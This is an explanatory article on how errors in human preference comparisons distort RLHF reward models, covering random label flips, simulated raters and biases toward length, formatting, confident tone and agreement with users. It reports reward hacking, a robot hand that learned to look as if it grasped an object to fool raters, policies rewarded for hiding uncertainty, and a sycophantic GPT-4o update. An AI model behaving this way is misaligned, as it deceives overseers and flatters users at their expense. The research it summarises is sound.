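# Errors in human preference judgments, and why complex tasks help to find them

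## How human comparisons are turned into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Usually a person compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks, train a separate network to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward when they train the AI system. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, describes RLHF as the central way of fine-tuning the leading large language models.

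A rater judges whether one output is better than another or the two are equal, and each such judgment is a comparison. The reward model is the network that scores each output, and the policy is the system being trained. Raters make mistakes. Some are random, and others favor outputs with a particular feature, such as length. The data doesn't mark which comparisons are correct, so the reward model can learn the mistakes too.

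### Why raters compare outputs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rises when the policy does well. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a rule that computes one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for current practice, gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted.

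A person could instead show the robot what to do, unless its body has many joints and doesn't resemble a human's. A person can't reward every move the policy makes, because training may take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had raters give feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, trained a reward model on that feedback, and used the model to score the rest.

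A rater who scores responses out of ten has to apply the same scale across hundreds of items, and different raters have to share that scale. Choosing the better of two responses avoids this problem, though it seems to give less information. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more easily than scores in some domains, and that comparisons were equally useful for learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities of text such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer for a model to imitate, but people can fairly easily say which of two attempts is better. The researcher Nathan Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on the subject, that almost everyone now trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps separate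 ratings only as supplementary data.

The choice of question affects the answer, however. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 finding by Lichtenstein and Slovic that people who choose A over B when asked to pick one may still rate B higher on a scale. Smaller details of the form matter too. Lambert notes that raters in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces even a rater who sees no difference to favor one side.

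### The training loop

The policy first produces outputs. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, these were Atari gameplay and movements of simulated robots, which a program cut into clips one to two seconds long. The researchers trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. They call this a crude way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

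Raters then compare the pairs. The contractors in these experiments read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending an average of three to five seconds on each. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equal" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare.

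The developers then train a reward model so that its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. For text outputs, developers usually start with an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number.

Finally the developers train the policy against the reward model. Christiano and colleagues ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the predicted reward in place of a real one. For language models, Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as

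average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's answer, and r the score from the reward model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model before this stage of training. τ sets how large the penalty is for this change. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, which is called reward hacking.

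The steps then repeat, since a changed policy produces new kinds of output that need new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran the steps simultaneously, and reported that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The standard tasks required only 30 minutes to five hours of human time. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward.

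### From choices to scores

A choice has no size, and the policy needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the rewards are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to every reward would not change any prediction, and a score of 7 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other outputs.

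To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −[m_A · ln P(A preferred to B) + m_B · ln P(B preferred to A)]

The weights m_A and m_B are 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 if the rater chose B, and one half each for a tie. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons.

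Suppose 100 raters compare the same two outputs and 73 choose A. The total loss is lowest when the gap is ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If 95 had chosen A, the best gap would have been ln(95/5), about 2.9. The 27 choices of B make the gap smaller because they count as evidence that A is only somewhat better. This is reasonable if people disagree because the outputs are close, but less so if some of the 27 were not paying attention. Christiano and colleagues therefore included a constant 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

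### What the formula takes for granted

Treating the fitted scores as human preferences requires assumptions beyond a good fit. Ghafouri and colleagues list three: each rater has a preference between the outputs, the comparison reports it accurately, and pooling the answers of raters who disagree recovers the one reward they share. They think this is a reasonable approximation when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly random, and pooling averages it out.

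A rater may have no stable preference to report. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy questions, many respondents' answers had almost no correlation with the answers they gave months later. Policy questions are very different from judging which of two programs runs, so the size of that effect does not carry over to RLHF. But Ghafouri and colleagues found some inconsistency in preference data too. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models, about 27% of the raters they examined gave scores at least 15 points apart on prompts that meant nearly the same thing.

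A rater with a settled view may still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. When asked to choose the more "helpful" answer, one rater might look for information and another for emotional support. Both can be consistent in their choices, so repeating the question will not reveal that they interpreted it differently.

The assumption of a shared reward rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose that most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce this, because the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. If the three majorities are equally large, the best-fitting reward model gives all three outputs the same score. Lambert traces the usual justification for a single number to a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which holds only for preferences that obey certain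 axioms, including one that rules out such cycles. He thinks the preferences in RLHF satisfy almost none of these axioms. Raters with different values are another problem for the assumption, because one score per output cannot be right for all of them.

### What is wanted, what raters approve and what the reward model scores

An error is a comparison that departs from a reference standard, which is whatever a study takes as the right answer. The standard might be the score of a game, a full set of unit tests for a program, or the verdict of an expert panel with no time limit. Christiano and colleagues had such a standard in the games and robot tasks, where the true reward was available but hidden from the policy. They could therefore replace the rater with a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The oracle makes no errors by that standard, so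 when training with it falls short, rater error is not the cause.

Under this definition, a comparison can depart from the reference standard and still help training. On some tasks, policies trained on human feedback did better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that human feedback may have provided a better-shaped reward, one that gives credit for progress before the policy scores any points. Tasks like the backflip have no true reward, so the researchers could only ask a person how well the result matched the goal, using one human judgment to check another.

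Three quantities are easy to confuse: how good an output is for its purpose, how much raters approve of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Only the reward model's score reaches the policy. Casper and colleagues stress that reward models learn from approval and not from any true measure of desirability, so they can give high scores to outputs that raters like but should not.

In one reported case, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, where it appeared to be grasping. The raters approved of this behavior, though nobody wanted it. The reward model may have had no fault, because it correctly predicted their approval.

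Errors can also enter the training signal after raters have judged correctly. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, in which a rater compared two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. One said only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political offices change hands. The rater correctly preferred the second answer, but it was also much longer, and the comparison does not record why the rater chose it. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward length, and would then favour a long wrong answer that the same rater would have rejected.

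Testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen shows how well its scores match the raters' approval, so a model that had copied all their biases could get a perfect score. Finding out whether the raters were right requires comparing their choices with a reference standard, and a good one is hard to get for most tasks that need human judgment.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Comparisons by people are now one of several sources of reward. When a program can verify the result, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code, developers can reward the policy directly for being correct. They can also use these checks to produce comparisons without a rater, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert describes developers as turning to preferences when there is no right answer, as in choosing between two poems. Developers can also have a language model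 make the comparisons, which Liu and colleagues cover as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The training loop is the same with an AI judge, and the judge may still be wrong.

The laboratories confirm, in varying detail, that people still take part. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that it pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not specify whether people or AI judges supplied it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data, and Google (2026) repeats the description in its training summary for European regulators.

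OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions conversations with users and material created by experienced professionals, but not comparisons. OpenAI's safety overview for that model lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its improvements in alignment, and such grading can come from a person, a model or a program. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern training. Very few developers publish both the comparisons and how they gathered them, and outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

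## Random errors: how often raters slip and what it costs

A distracted rater may pick the worse of two outputs for reasons unrelated to either one. Such an error is random if it is equally likely to favor either output, whatever their features. A reward model trained on enough comparisons can average out most random errors, but the number of comparisons required depends on how often raters slip and on which pairs they do so.

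### Three models of random error

The Bradley–Terry model includes one random error, logistic noise. The chance that a rater picks the worse output falls from 27% at a gap of 1 in true reward to 0.7% at a gap of 5. Some researchers multiply the gap by a constant β, which they call rationality. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the synthetic oracle. Logistic noise causes errors mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice also does the least harm.

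A careless rater ignores the outputs and answers at random with a fixed probability c, so she makes mistakes even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer because they thought a person's chance of error never falls to zero, however much better one output is. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so at that rate she gets about 5% of the most obvious pairs wrong.

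In the third model, the label flip, the rater decides as usual, but with probability e the dataset records the opposite answer, perhaps because she pressed the wrong key. Flips at rate e have the same effect on the data as careless answers at rate c = 2e. A report of "20% noise" may therefore mean that 20% of answers were flipped or that 20% were random, which is equivalent to flipping 10%.

### What flips do to the fitted reward

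Let P be the chance that the rater prefers A. The dataset records A if she prefers A and no flip occurs, or if she prefers B and a flip does occur:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

For a true gap of 1, P is about 73%. If e is 0.2, P′ is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.731, or about 64%. A reward model that fits these answers perfectly gives the outputs a gap of ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57.

Larger gaps shrink more: a gap of 3 becomes 1.22, and a gap of 5 becomes 1.36. No fitted gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39, because raters pick the worse output at least 20% of the time. The better output still scores higher as long as e is below 0.5, but the reward model barely separates a bad output from a disastrous one. The policy also changes less in training, because the rewards have shrunk and the KL penalty has not.

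Data with flipped labels also no longer fits the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A scores 1 point above B, B scores 1 above C, and C scores 1 above D, so that A scores 3 above D. After flips, the three small gaps add up to 1.71, while direct comparisons of A with D imply a gap of 1.22. No set of scores matches both, so the reward model can only fit the comparisons approximately.

A developer who knows e can correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did for careless answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

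corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(recorded choice) − e · loss(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, the correction multiplies the loss on the recorded choice by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss on the opposite choice. Averaged over many flips, the result equals the loss on clean data. At e = 0.5, the answers carry no information and the denominator is zero. The correction assumes that every pair has the same flip rate.

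Even with the right correction, flips make data less informative. On close pairs, they multiply the better output's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size. A developer therefore needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons at e = 0.1 as with no flips, 2.8 times as many at 0.2, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the true reward that a system loses by always choosing the output with the highest estimated reward. Without any assumption about how clearly the best output wins its comparisons, the bound grows with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. As the wins become clearer, the bound approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound falls from about 0.1 toward 0.001,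 ignoring constants.

### Asking several raters

Suppose five raters judge an obvious pair and each independently errs 20% of the time. Their majority is wrong only if at least three err, which happens 5.8% of the time. On the pair with a gap of 1, each rater picks the better output 64% of the time and the majority picks it about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one rater who never slips (73%).

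Majority voting works only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose all raters misjudge the same 10% of pairs, perhaps because of a flaw that nobody notices, and each rater errs independently on 11% of the rest. Each rater is still wrong about 20% of the time, but the majority of five is wrong on 11% of pairs. Adding more raters cannot bring this below 10%.

### Simulated raters on robot tasks

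These calculations cover the reward model but not the policy that learns from it. To study both, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated raters whose true reward they knew. Their benchmark has two walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot, and two tasks for a robot arm, which must press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Each simulated rater differs from the oracle in one respect:

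- The stochastic rater chooses with logistic noise, with β set to 1.
- The mistaken rater flips 10% of its answers.
- The myopic rater gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping rater gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward.
- The equal rater declares a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same reward.

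Lee and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms and compared their returns with those of policies trained on the true reward. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping rater and the equal rater, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal raters were more useful than the oracle, possibly because the oracle's firm choice between two nearly equal clips overstates the difference. Label smoothing, which treats each choice as 95% certain, barely helped against flipped choices.

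*B-Pref* reports these results as graphs. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms, with most of the same raters, and adds a task in which a robot arm hammers a screw into a wall.

| Simulated rater | Two-legged walker (return) | Four-legged walker (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
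| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 30% flips | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Results varied widely between runs, so the differences among the first four rows may mean little on the harder tasks. The drop in the last row is much larger, even though Cheng and colleagues used two to four times as many comparisons at 30% flips as at rates below 20%. At 10% flips, PEBBLE still scored 749 on the two-legged walker and pressed the button 93% of the time.

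The RIME algorithm drops answers that are very unlikely under the current reward model and reverses the most unlikely ones. With 30% of answers flipped, it raised the success rate on the button task from 22% to 80%, but with half as many comparisons its success rate was only 39%.

Only the stochastic and mistaken raters in this simulated group make random errors in the strict sense. The myopic rater's errors are systematic. It makes the same choice every time it sees the same pair, and its errors always favor the clip with the better ending, so five myopic raters would do no better than one. The skipping rater never picks the worse clip, but it leaves the reward model with little data on poor behavior. The equal rater replaces a slight preference with a tie, which favors neither clip.

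### Where random error becomes systematic

Real raters probably don't slip at the same rate on every pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant e with a function N(A, B), the chance of a flip on that pair. If N is constant, the errors are uniform flips. In other versions, flips occur when the two clips show similar movements, when their joint torques differ greatly, or when the current reward model can hardly separate them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes a similar approach to text, using a neural network to estimate the chance of a flip from the content and from how the two responses relate.

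Li and colleagues trained robots with RIME, which Cheng and colleagues had designed for uniform flips. On a simulated running robot, the average return was 473 with 30% uniform flips, but 182 when the same share of flips fell on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model. At 40%, the returns were 309 and 2, respectively. For the two-legged walker, uniform flips did more harm at 30%, with a return of 363, compared with 498 for flips on the hardest pairs. These averages, from five runs with a wide spread, suggest that it matters which pairs have errors, but that no one pattern of errors is worst for every task.

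Li and colleagues also used Qwen 2.5 VL, an AI model that reads images, as the rater. On a pole-balancing task, its smallest version got 46% of comparisons wrong. The policy trained on its answers still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the errors were between nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. With larger versions of the model, which made far fewer errors, the policies trained on uniform flips did better, though the researchers ran those versions only once.

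Errors that cluster on similar pairs can still be random, as long as they don't favor outputs with a particular feature. Flips on clips with very different torques are harder to classify. If the faster runner usually applies more torque, most of these flips favor the clip with less torque, and the reward model can learn to prefer weak movements. In a clearer case from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped text comparisons by length so that shorter answers looked better. These errors are systematic because they consistently favor short answers, and collecting more comparisons flipped this way would only make the reward model more confident in that preference.

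### How often real raters err

Few preference datasets come with a reference standard, so estimates of real raters' error rates are scarce. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in training language models are noisy, meaning they disagree with a standard such as experts' preferences. But only one of the ten earlier results in its table concerns people. That result is a rate of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The other nine concern AI judges and reward models, so they are weak evidence about human error.

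*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports widespread noise in public datasets, whether people or AI systems labeled them. It relies on Cleanlab, a program that estimates which labels are wrong.

Cheng and colleagues asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. The students had heard only the goal of the task, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. The function is imperfect, so some of the disagreements may not be the students' errors.

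Christiano and colleagues measured how much less useful human comparisons were than an oracle's, but did not count the human errors. On most of their Atari games, the human comparisons worked as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, and were often about as useful as a set of oracle comparisons 40% smaller. They suggest that human error may explain the gap, but also mention inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked.

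Agreement between raters is easier to measure because it needs no reference standard. Turning it into an error rate takes further assumptions. If two raters err independently at rate e on pairs with an obvious answer, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of 20% gives 68% agreement between raters, so the 32% disagreement rate overstates the error rate. In MT-Bench, disagreement of 19 to 37% implies an error rate of only 11 to 25% if the people who supplied the standard were as fallible as the crowd workers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20%.

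Raters agree less often on close pairs, even when they are careful. Two raters whose only errors come from logistic noise agree on 61% of pairs with a quality gap of 1, and on half of the pairs whose outputs are equally good. Raters who slip on 27% of obvious pairs would also agree 61% of the time. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether raters disagree because the pairs are close, because they slip, because they want different things, or because a rater judges the same pair differently on another day. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly even when that answer is wrong.

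### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can control the error rate by corrupting the data themselves. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as their reference standard. They had it label pairs of answers from a much smaller language model, then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored the smaller model's new answers higher than its answers from before this training. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation.

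The researchers tried uniform flips, logistic noise, and random noise added to each answer's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage. Below 30% errors, each 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% errors but made it worse at 50%. This roughly matches the flip formula, in which the data needed to offset errors rises slowly at first and then without limit as the error rate e approaches 0.5.

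Low error rates seem to have done less harm here than on the robot tasks, possibly in part because there was more data. Cheng and colleagues trained the two-legged walker on 500 comparisons at low error rates, while Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each of 93,000 Reddit posts.

Gao and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results worse. Removing the pairs with the smallest gaps helped against logistic noise and noisy scores, even when it discarded more than half of the data, because those errors are concentrated in close pairs. It did not help against uniform flips, which are equally common in close and obvious pairs. They measured the gaps with the reference model, which a developer working with real human comparisons would not have.

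Reward models can also tolerate some random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted 25% of the labels in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. A reward model trained on these labels scored 0.804 on the RewardBench test, close to its score with clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about the same as guessing.

Accuracy tests can miss part of the damage, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. It tracked the accuracy of two reward models and their margin, the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The margin halved at 16% swaps for the smaller model, DeBERTa, and at 33% for the larger one, Gemma-2-2B, but accuracy did not fall at the same rate. The flip formula predicts this difference, because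 flips shrink gaps before they reverse any. It also predicts that the margin should halve by 25% swaps at the latest. Gemma's margin held up better than that, perhaps because of the model's greater capacity.

With half of the labels randomly swapped, the comparisons contained no information about which answer was better. Yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. Random swaps give no reason to prefer longer answers, so this preference came from the reward model's training and not from the raters.

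## Systematic errors: when raters are swayed in the same direction

A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness makes systematic errors, nearly all of which favor the longer answer. If most raters do this, their errors add up, and the reward model learns to reward length as well as quality.

### How a bias enters the reward

Suppose output A is better than output B by 1 in true reward, but B has a confident tone that sways raters by 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters then choose as if B were better by 0.5:

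P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(1 − 1.5))] = 38%

A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives A a gap of −0.5, so it ranks the worse output higher. More comparisons only make this estimate more precise. With 100 comparisons, the fitted gap will usually fall between −0.9 and −0.1. With 10,000, it will usually fall between −0.54 and −0.46, far from the true value of 1.

Majority voting makes systematic errors worse. One rater picks A 38% of the time, but a majority of five picks it 28% of the time, a majority of 25 about 10%, and a majority of 101 less than 1%.

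More generally, let f(y) be the amount of the feature in output y, and let b be how strongly the feature sways raters. The reward model then learns r(y) + b · f(y) instead of r(y). It ranks two outputs in the wrong order whenever the feature favors the worse one by more than the difference in quality. If A were better by 3 in the example, the fitted gap would be 1.5 and A would still win 82% of the time, so the bias does the most damage when the outputs are fairly close in quality.

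A bias that raters share produces a consistent set of scores, so a poor fit won't reveal it as it can with label flips, which leave gaps that don't add up. Researchers look for shared bias by changing one feature of an output while holding the rest as constant as they can, or by checking which features predict the choices in existing data.

### Length

By 2024, researchers had found that answer length correlated with raters' choices in public preference datasets. Reward models from that period learned the pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, OpenAssistant's 2023 DeBERTa model, alongside four newer ones.

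One experiment used school math problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Padding doesn't change whether a solution is right, so a reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often with or without it. The reward model DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it often chose the correct solution when that solution was padded.

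Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer who assumes in 2026 that reward models favor length may therefore strengthen a bias against it.

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models by finding and removing the direction in each network's internal activations that best separated padded from concise solutions. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

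None of this shows what people prefer when length is the only difference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers to test the effect of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

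Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). For length, the reward models scored the longer version higher about 60% of the time.

The people in this study probably took more care than many working raters do. They judged at most three pairs per feature, and for most features they had to justify each choice in writing. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took only a few seconds over each pair. The results show that attentive people can resist padding, but hurried raters may still fall for it.

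### Formatting

People and reward models mostly agree on lists and headings. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on about 15% of pairs, compared with over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The same preference appears in these reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these as human choices, but the data combines several datasets, and some of the labels may come from AI systems.

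A list often comes with other qualities, such as better organization, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of formatting. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influences in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using seven preference datasets from which they had removed questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a small number of recurring patterns, on the differences between paired answers. A language model then described each pattern in words, such as "uses emojis". They used a regression to estimate how much each pattern changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

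Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. When Movva and colleagues left out the control for length, features resembling length also predicted raters' choices, so the link between length and preference is still present in the data.

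These are correlations, and some may reflect a cause that the regression left out. A reward model can still learn them, because it is trained on the same data and cannot distinguish causes from coincidences.

### Assertive tone

Confident writing can make a false statement seem true. In the main experiment on raters, from 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2024) asked five language models to summarize news, describe products and write how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure, or to use complex or simple language.

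One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, such as false statements or details that contradicted the request, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to provide a reference standard.

The crowdworkers missed many errors, and they missed more in assertive outputs. They reported factual errors and inconsistencies with the request at lower rates than the researchers did, by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points in cautious outputs and 17 to 22 in assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

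The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations may be biased. Cautious instructions made the models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, so the main analysis excludes refusals. Including them did not change the conclusions much.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that confidence raised the scores or that better answers sounded more confident. But the error counts suggest that tone affects judgment, because the raters were supposed to mark only whether an error was present. They may have relied on tone because they lacked knowledge or time.

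In newer preference data, the effect of tone depends on who is choosing and what they are discussing. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, while giving a definitive answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where raters often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, stating a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points, and refusing to express any opinion lowered it by 14. The PRISM raters apparently wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking sides.

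Reward models penalize expressions of doubt even when the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. When they added the phrase only to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one stated without doubt. A policy could therefore score better by hiding its uncertainty, whether its answer is right or wrong. This experiment doesn't show whether the bias came from raters or developed in training.

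### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found it in several commercial assistants. The paper also found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win in existing human comparisons, which suggests that raters contributed to the problem.

Bharadwaj and colleagues got a different result when they isolated flattery. People chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time, while AI judges such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. But the rewritten answers were sometimes heavy-handed, with lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Raters may not be swayed by open flattery but still prefer an answer that subtly agrees with the user's opinion.

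Current reward models often favor a user's wrong answer. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The best of the five models switched to the user's answer in 24% of cases, and the worst, DeBERTa, in 63%. One of the newer models, from the Allen Institute for AI, switched in 58% of cases. It also favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so it may have given the user's opinion a lot of weight whether or not the user was right.

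Removing one direction from the activations worked for length, but here it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Users are often right, so agreement is some evidence of quality, and a reward model that ignored it completely would lose useful information.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Paid raters usually follow written instructions and may be judging answers to other people's questions, while ordinary users judge answers to their own questions without instructions. Users may also want to be entertained or comforted, and they are the ones a sycophantic answer flatters.

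Movva and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds of feedback. Jokes and flippant remarks helped answers on LMArena and Reddit but hurt them in HH-RLHF. On LMArena, answers that refused a request did 31 points worse, and in many of these cases the refusal was appropriate and the winning answer was unsafe. In HH-RLHF, answers that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing did 14 points worse. The people in these datasets also answered different kinds of prompts, so their role doesn't explain all of the difference.

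A reward model trained on LMArena choices picked the right answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would have scored 25%. Purely random errors in the choices could have lowered the score to about 25%, but a score this far below that means the model had learned the wrong preference. Reversing the 1,000 choices that most clearly went against a refusal raised the score to 46.2% and left performance on other subjects about the same.

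OpenAI had trouble with user feedback in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

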